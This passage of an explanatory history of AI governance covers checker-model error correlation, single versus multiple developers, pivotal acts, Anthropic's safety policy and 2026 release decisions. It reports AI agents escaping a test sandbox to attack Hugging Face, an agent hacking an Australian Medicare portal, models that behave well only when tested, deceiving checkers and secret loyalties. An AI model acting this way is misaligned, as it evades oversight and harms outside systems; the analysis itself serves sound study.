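*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a model and its checker each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4 percent of false claims would get past both. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between the errors of models from the same family, which would raise that share to 9.8 percent. Choosing a checker from another family lowered the correlation to 0.26, but 8.2 percent would still get through. Halving both models' error rates would help much more, cutting the share to 4.2 percent even at a correlation of 0.36.

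In the actual tests, switching model families made even less difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the researchers used another method to read the models' internal activity. The researchers had also fixed the claims in advance, whereas a misaligned model trying to deceive its checker could choose the claims the checker was most likely to accept. If the two models made similar mistakes, the misaligned model might use its own to guess which claims would work.

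## 2021 and 2022: Would one developer or many be safer?

In 2021 several people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, reasoning that another frontier developer would make the field safer if it was careful. Others who worried about AI were less sure. Over the next two years they published arguments about what many competing developers might do, what a single dominant one might do, and whether anyone could persuade the existing developers to slow down.

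### The case for a careful leader

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, started Anthropic with his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy there, and several colleagues. The colleagues included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Jaan Tallinn, the early investor in DeepMind, led a first funding round of $124 million. By Ben Cottier's later estimate, that was about two and a half times what OpenAI had spent on all its computing for GPT-3.

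Anthropic explained its reasoning in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study it. A company at the frontier can also set norms, since rivals and legislators are more likely to copy a precaution that a leading company already takes. And if it gets ahead, it can use some of its lead time for testing. Demis Hassabis had hoped for a single project without close rivals, whereas Anthropic accepted that it would have rivals and tried to influence them.

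The plan works only if the company can stay near the frontier without speeding up other developers, and if its leaders will recognise a danger and stop even when stopping is expensive.

An early episode gives some support to the second assumption. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, but the delay did not stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, by which time the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

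The first assumption is harder to defend. A new frontier company hires researchers, buys computing power and puts more competitive pressure on its rivals. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning in its 2018 Charter to justify staying at the cutting edge. DeepMind's founders made safety a condition of selling their company, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the one before, but the field ended up with three such developers. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started another, Safe Superintelligence. Google and Meta would have competed anyway, so nobody can say how much these founders contributed to the later speed.

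Another problem is that a careful company's own staff decide whether its models are safe enough. If they believe their rivals are more reckless, they can justify continuing in almost any circumstances, because stopping would let one of those rivals take the lead.

### Why a company might release a system it cannot control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covers AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks. Carlsmith asked why anyone would release such a system if it would seek power in ways its developers did not intend. Companies normally have good reason not to sell dangerous products. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

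Carlsmith expects that developers would not release an obviously unreliable system. He worries more about a system that does useful work and behaves well in tests, perhaps because it can tell when it is being tested. Its developer may think it is safe, or may expect any trouble to be small and easy to correct.

Even a developer that sees the danger may go ahead with a release, because it keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. As an invented example, suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company, worth $300 billion, and costs the world $10 trillion. The company's expected loss is $3 billion, so the release looks profitable to it, but the world's expected loss is $100 billion. Carlsmith compares this problem to carbon emissions, which create the same incentive.

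As in the race models, competition also puts pressure on companies to cut their safety work. Even if the careful companies refuse, the least careful one may pull ahead and end up with the most powerful systems.

More developers can mean more risk even without a race, because some will be overconfident or greedier than the rest. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a system it cannot control, the risk that at least one does so is 5 percent with one developer, 23 percent with five and 64 percent with twenty. On these assumptions, five developers would be safer than one only if the lone developer were more than four times as likely as each of the five to release such a system.

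That is possible, because a lone developer would have no competitor's mistakes to learn from and few qualified outsiders to correct it. The chances are also not really independent, since developers who use the same methods may all succeed or all fail. In that case, the extra developers add less risk than the calculation implies.

Carlsmith was cautious about his own argument. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet regulation, lawsuits and customers have kept them from abandoning safety, and he thought only evidence could settle whether AI would be similar. The comparison was not very reassuring in 2022, when no regulator had to approve a new AI model before its release. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at roughly 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential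 risk*.

### Harm without a culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought looking for a reckless developer could miss the problem. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagined several technology companies selling software that can manage a business. In his scenario, firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms trade with each other faster than people can follow, and eventually build their own machines and improve their own software.

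For a while people get cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the firms are doing harm. By the time people realise that the firms no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the firms to shut them down. The firms slowly use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch told the story three times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter ones give way. All three versions have the same outcome because competition to produce more drives them, regardless of who takes each step. Critch called this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant, who keep going if one person wanders off, regardless of who is in front.

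If Critch is right, fixing or closing one company achieves little, because another will take its place. He wanted AI systems with strong preferences against harming humanity, but also less competitive pressure and better ways for companies to cooperate.

His story leaves a gap, though. If each firm's AI faithfully served its owners, it would warn them about the water and the oxygen, and they would presumably tell it to stop. For the disaster to happen, the owners must have let their systems stop consulting them, perhaps because meetings slowed the firm down, and must also have failed to agree with other owners to slow down together. Both failures are plausible, and antitrust law already makes such agreements hard, but in that case imperfect alignment is part of the cause.

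The story also does not depend much on how many companies develop AI. The same thing could happen if a thousand firms competed using software from a single developer, because the pressure comes from competition among the firms that use AI.

### One laboratory that stops the others

If other developers are the danger, the first to build a safe AGI could use it to stop the rest by force. People in the field call this kind of decisive step a *pivotal act*. Proponents argue that an unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first developer's AGI is safe, someone else will eventually build one that is not. They conclude that the first developer should destroy its rivals' hardware, for example with drones that carry small electromagnetic weapons.

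In *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), Critch agreed with both premises but rejected the conclusion. He argued that before a company had AGI, it would probably have other surprising capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He thought humanity should have some way to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build it.

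He also thought the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Employees who left would tell competitors about it, and a competitor that expects an attack on its machines has a strong reason to build AGI first. A team willing to act against the rest of the world would struggle to work with outsiders, and perhaps to trust new recruits. To carry out the plan, it would also have to rely on an AGI that might be deceiving it.

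*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the idea by arguing that general scepticism about heroic actions proves little, because AGI would be a new kind of event and a rule of thumb does not show when an exception applies. This is a fair reply to people who reject pivotal acts because they have never seen one, but it does not address Critch's point about frightened rivals, which concerns the years before AGI exists.

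In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch preferred to reach the same result through many institutions, because this would make relations between laboratories and militaries less dangerous. The difficulty is that if a second developer is a few months behind, the institutions have only a few months to act.

### Persuading the few

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people worried about AI would sooner try to design a perfectly good superintelligence than ask others not to build a bad one. She thought they had given up too early on the second, simpler approach. Her essay appeared in December 2022, when only a few companies could train the largest models. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce "a decent slow-down", though she said she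 had little evidence for this.

Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all. In her simplest game, building costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units, so both should build. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. One player's expected results become:

| | The other builds | The other does not |
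|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now do whatever the other does. With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. In between, two players who trust each other can both hold back. Grace invented the payoffs, so these thresholds don't apply to real AI. But the game shows why companies with the same rivals may disagree about whether to race. An executive who thinks disaster is unlikely will want to build even if competitors promise to stop.

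Another of Grace's models considers a careful developer facing a rival that spends nothing on safety. If the developer works only on safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50 percent to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of its safety work. Grace gave an unaligned AI a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. She also assumed that the rival would sometimes use its victory badly. The developer's best choice was still to work only on safety and lose the race. This would make little business sense, and it fails if the rival ignores the research, but it shows that careful developers do not always need to win.

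Grace cited precedents for restraint. Countries with very different cultures have all largely avoided cloning humans, without a detailed agreement against it, and public dislike, even among people who know little about the technology, has slowed genetic engineering.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about misaligned AI, was much more pessimistic. He argued that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that five more developers would be able to do it within two years of the first. Grace replied that even a year or two would be valuable for research and politics, and that regulation and public disapproval often slow a technology for longer. Yudkowsky's objection is still the main limit on her argument about ten leaders, because more people have to be convinced as the technology gets cheaper.

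She was sceptical of joining a company to make it safer, because if a superhuman AI will pursue unacceptable aims no matter who builds it, the good intentions of whoever switches it on matter very little. But she admitted that reality is more complicated and said she would still "pay a lot to be in the room".

### A system that obeys too few people

Nearly all of these arguments are about AI systems that escape human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish this from harmful human use, which can begin with a system "working exactly as intended". The safest number of developers is different for each danger. A company with a two-year lead has time to test its systems, but during that time it also has capabilities that nobody else can match.

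*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examined the second danger. It describes how AI could let someone seize power without other people's cooperation. Coups have failed before because people refused to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

The secret loyalties the report warns about could also spread. The leader of an AI company might plant one in systems that the government later buys. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, a disloyal system could pass its secret loyalty on to later systems, with few human engineers left to notice.

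Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help anyone take power illegally, and to let outside auditors search them for hidden loyalties. They also want several bodies to have access to powerful capabilities, so that each can resist the others. Having more developers can help with this, but only if their capabilities are similar, because five companies offer little protection against a sixth that is two years ahead.

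The two dangers can also combine. One reader of Forethought's report pointed out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI with power and could not easily use other humans to watch it. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to take power itself.

A large survey suggests that experts worry about concentrated power roughly as much as about misaligned AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated the risks they knew about and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe within five years,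 both without new precautions and with practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth in average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its position means little. When participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5 percent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

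The 18 percent covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as coups, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe. Participants were specialists in AI risk without proven records as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants expected practical measures to cut the risk from competition by about ten percentage points and the risk from concentrated power by about seven. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical measures alone cannot easily change.

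### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic put the idea of a careful leader into writing with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

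Other leading companies published similar policies, and GovAI reports that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's theory of influence. Legislators would have had less reason to believe that a leading developer could follow such a policy if a company without a frontier model had written it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company also blamed "heightened competition" and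 a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The argument is coherent, and Yudkowsky had said something similar about laboratories that hold back alone. But Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google when it made the promise in 2023. It said it had expected the industry to agree about the risks by now, which suggests that it had relied on its rivals more than the policy's wording implied. If pausing is unwise whenever rivals keep going, a careful leading developer can pause only when it is far ahead or when everyone pauses together.

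Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes risk reports, external review and commitments related to competitors. External review is better than a company judging itself in private, but reviewers who find a problem may not have the power to stop a model. Anthropic can also change the rules quickly, and it lists three further versions by 26 May.

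*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they cannot all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

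Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. No rival had agreed to do the same. Anthropic was therefore willing to slow down alone for a while, even though it no longer promised to.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is unsurprisingly much shorter than the delay, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and other companies kept working. The estimate does not measure what Anthropic's safety staff can accomplish in six extra weeks, which could make that one model safer even if the rest of the field barely slows down.

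## 2022 to 2026: Who decides when a system is released

Anthropic alone decided to delay its next model in November 2026. Companies have usually made the decision to release a model alone too. Critics of concentrated control expect this to lead to bad decisions that no outsider can question in time. Court testimony and government files now show in some detail who made several of these decisions, who knew about them and who could have stopped them.

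### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

In June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller developers, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*. The three companies advised developers to forbid harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce the ban with usage limits, content filters and checks on customers' applications before these go live. They also advised developers to test each model thoroughly, document its known weaknesses and publish what they learn about misuse.

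The advice on running a service is sensible, but it doesn't cover who should decide to launch one. A company could follow all of it without telling its board or a regulator about a new model. The advice came with no inspections or penalties. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support but didn't promise in them to follow it. Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on foundation models, welcomed the advice but wrote that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

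### Galactica and the Bing trial

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to help people summarise research and write reference articles. Users got the public demo to produce confident-sounding nonsense with invented citations, and Meta took it down within three days.

Meta decided both to launch the demo and to withdraw it, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop the launch. Scientists could still embarrass Meta into withdrawing the demo, because anyone could try it and its faults were easy to see. But Meta had also published the model's weights and could not get those back.

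Microsoft's trial of a new Bing chatbot in India was much harder for outsiders to criticise. Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such trials. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021, well before any law required them, and that the two companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release. But Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

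Futurism reports that some testers were describing the chatbot's faults on a Microsoft support forum by late November 2022, more than two months before Bing's wider launch. Semafor complained that Microsoft did not at first reveal the trial or what it had learned from it. These reports probably concern the same trial, though some testers may not have been using GPT-4.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing the wider launch, but Microsoft went ahead in February 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Business Today (2023). The chatbot soon began insulting and lying to users, and Microsoft restricted its answers. OpenAI apparently could not overrule Microsoft, its largest investor.

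The joint board could have stopped the trial if Microsoft had asked it first. A trial is often where people first discover what a model does outside the laboratory, though a company may be tempted to treat a small one as less than a release. Ordinary users found the faults early in this trial, but their discovery made little difference.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that the company rushed the launch because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic did have an early version of Claude, but had chosen not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. If Mallaby is right, the unreleased model still helped to speed up the race.

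OpenAI's outside directors seem to have had no part in the decision. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, told the court that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

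Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. Toner's evidence carries more weight because she had already given the same account in a 2024 podcast (Bloomberg). Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider).

The silence was arguably reasonable, because boards do not normally approve every small product and OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview. Developers could already use similar models through its API. When some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000.

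OpenAI's board had an unusual job, though, because the company's Charter committed it to worrying about races between developers. The staff badly misjudged how much attention the launch would attract, and the directors had no chance to correct them, but the directors might well have made the same mistake. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's management could act without its board, and weaker evidence that a better-informed board would have stopped the launch.

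ChatGPT's launch had a large effect on competitors. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after the launch, around the time Google merged its AI laboratories, Demis Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

### The companies' case for gradual release

Earlier in 2022, OpenAI had argued that releasing models made them safer. In a post on safety and misuse, it wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most, and its existing tests turned out to have limitations. It had released GPT-2 in stages three years earlier for much the same reason.

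Altman made a similar argument about ChatGPT. In a 2023 interview for *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he said he had no regrets about the launch and considered it a great public service. He said OpenAI "could have gone off and just built this" privately. On this view, releasing weak systems gives the public time to adjust before strong ones arrive and avoids the shock that would follow years of secret work.

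Users found faults in Galactica and Bing very quickly, which supports part of the argument for gradual release. But a company learns from a release only if it acts on what users find. Microsoft had complaints about Bing from India for two months and launched it anyway. OpenAI's release was gradual only from OpenAI's point of view, because it gave Google a reason to hurry.

None of this explains why a company should make the decision by itself. OpenAI could have released ChatGPT just as gradually after telling its directors.

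### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*). The nonprofit's board still controlled the company, so the directors were entitled to dismiss him.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes some of what the directors had found. In the winter of 2022 Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to discover that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. These complaints mattered because part-time directors rely on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company, and may never question a wrong answer he gives them about a safety review.

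The board did not persuade the staff, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft offered them jobs. CBS News reports that when Altman asked Mira Murati, the technology chief, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she texted back, "Sam this is very bad." Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had sown "chaos" and distrust among the executives, but that she had also been "concerned about the company completely blowing up".

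Altman returned within five days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and getting the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for the new one. Musk's side called this a coup that Microsoft had helped engineer. Altman testified that the board had invited him back and that he returned because he cared about the mission and the people.

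Musk had told his co-founders in 2017 that their greatest power was their ability to leave, and events in 2023 proved him right. The employees could leave together for Microsoft, which could give them computers and already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. DeepMind's founders had no comparable offer when they negotiated with Google. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter.

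The directors weakened their position by explaining so little, and a better-prepared board might have won. The employees' motives were mixed, since many held a financial stake in the company and would have lost a lot of money if it collapsed. Staff pressure had looked like a check on management in 2018, when it made Google give up Project Maven, but at OpenAI it defeated the directors responsible for overseeing management.

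The dispute was about candour, and the board was not trying to block a particular model. But the outcome showed future directors what could happen if they opposed both the staff and the company that supplied the computers. Olson wrote in April 2026 that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination".

### A committee that can delay a model

Directors can delay a model with much less disruption than dismissing a chief executive would cause, and OpenAI's have done so. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the 2026 trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

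A September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's change of structure in 2025, quotes his testimony. The testimony counts against the claim that concentrated control leaves nobody able to say no. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also help the committee, because they require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security.

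However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why. Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee can do its job properly. Its members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that they had their own staff. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The agreements require a second such director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one when the report came out. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

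### Breaches during testing

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved systems that OpenAI had not released. On 21 July, the company revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. Around 700 joined the attack.

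OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming its cybersecurity tests three days later. The monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

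A committee that reviews models before release might not have heard about any of this. By September OpenAI had said that Kolter's committee would oversee the investigation, but it had not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from one agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

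| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency, Services Australia, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the first delay is understandable. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government system for at least 29 days while the agency that could close it was unaware.

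The Australian government was also slow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept access to the server.

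The harm was therefore probably small, but Australians had no say in whether OpenAI should release such an agent onto the internet. American politicians have also had difficulty getting answers. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI in August to request the logs of its security incidents, though a letter from one member does not oblige a company to provide them. He called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs.

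### The dismissal of three safety researchers

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave few details but said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

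The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed the letter to Kolter's committee and two other advisory bodies, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

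Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs rules about confidential information, especially when its models can break into computers. But OpenAI's management made the decision, and only management knew both the rules and the evidence. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now tell evaluators less than they should, because they do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. That would make the access Altman had promised outside evaluators weeks earlier less valuable.

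### Which checks have legal force

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, no American law required a developer to tell anyone about a new frontier model. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and comply with whistleblower protections (Center Forward, 2026). New York passed a similar law in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to IAPP. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that has some extra requirements (KPMG, 2026).

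California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. New York's limit is 72 hours. If OpenAI had been given 15 days from 12 August to report the Medicare breach, its deadline would have fallen two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. But the breach may not have qualified, since California generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. The report would also have gone to officials in California, who had no duty to protect an Australian website.

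The whistleblower protections cover employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can act on it, but they may not cover employees who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

These laws mostly hold companies to their own written policies, which can reward a company for committing to less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its older and more demanding policy, covers models in internal use and calls for tests by third parties. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework applies largely to released models and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework, so the law gives it less reason to follow the older one. It still follows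 parts of the older framework, and it paused some training when its Astra model approached a critical level of cyber capability.

The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for assessing frontier models with federal agencies and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. It also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. If so, the government can already restrict some models by law, though only through rules designed to control exports.

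| Check | Is it binding? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general | Yes, but only on OpenAI | Yes, through the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Export licences | Yes, where the government requires one | Only for exports |
| Federal assessments under the June 2026 order | No | No |
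| Evaluations by groups such as METR | No, they need the company's consent | No |
| The 2022 deployment practices | No | No |

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are the strongest of these for a single company. They require OpenAI to adopt its 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a leading rival and assist it instead. But they exist because OpenAI began as a charity and needed permission to restructure. Google, Meta and Anthropic have no such agreements.

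Congress has considered giving officials a more general power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In June, one frontier developer had proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Companies would then have one set of rules to follow. If Congress overrode state laws but dropped the power to block models, developers would still decide when to release them, and no state could pass a stricter law.
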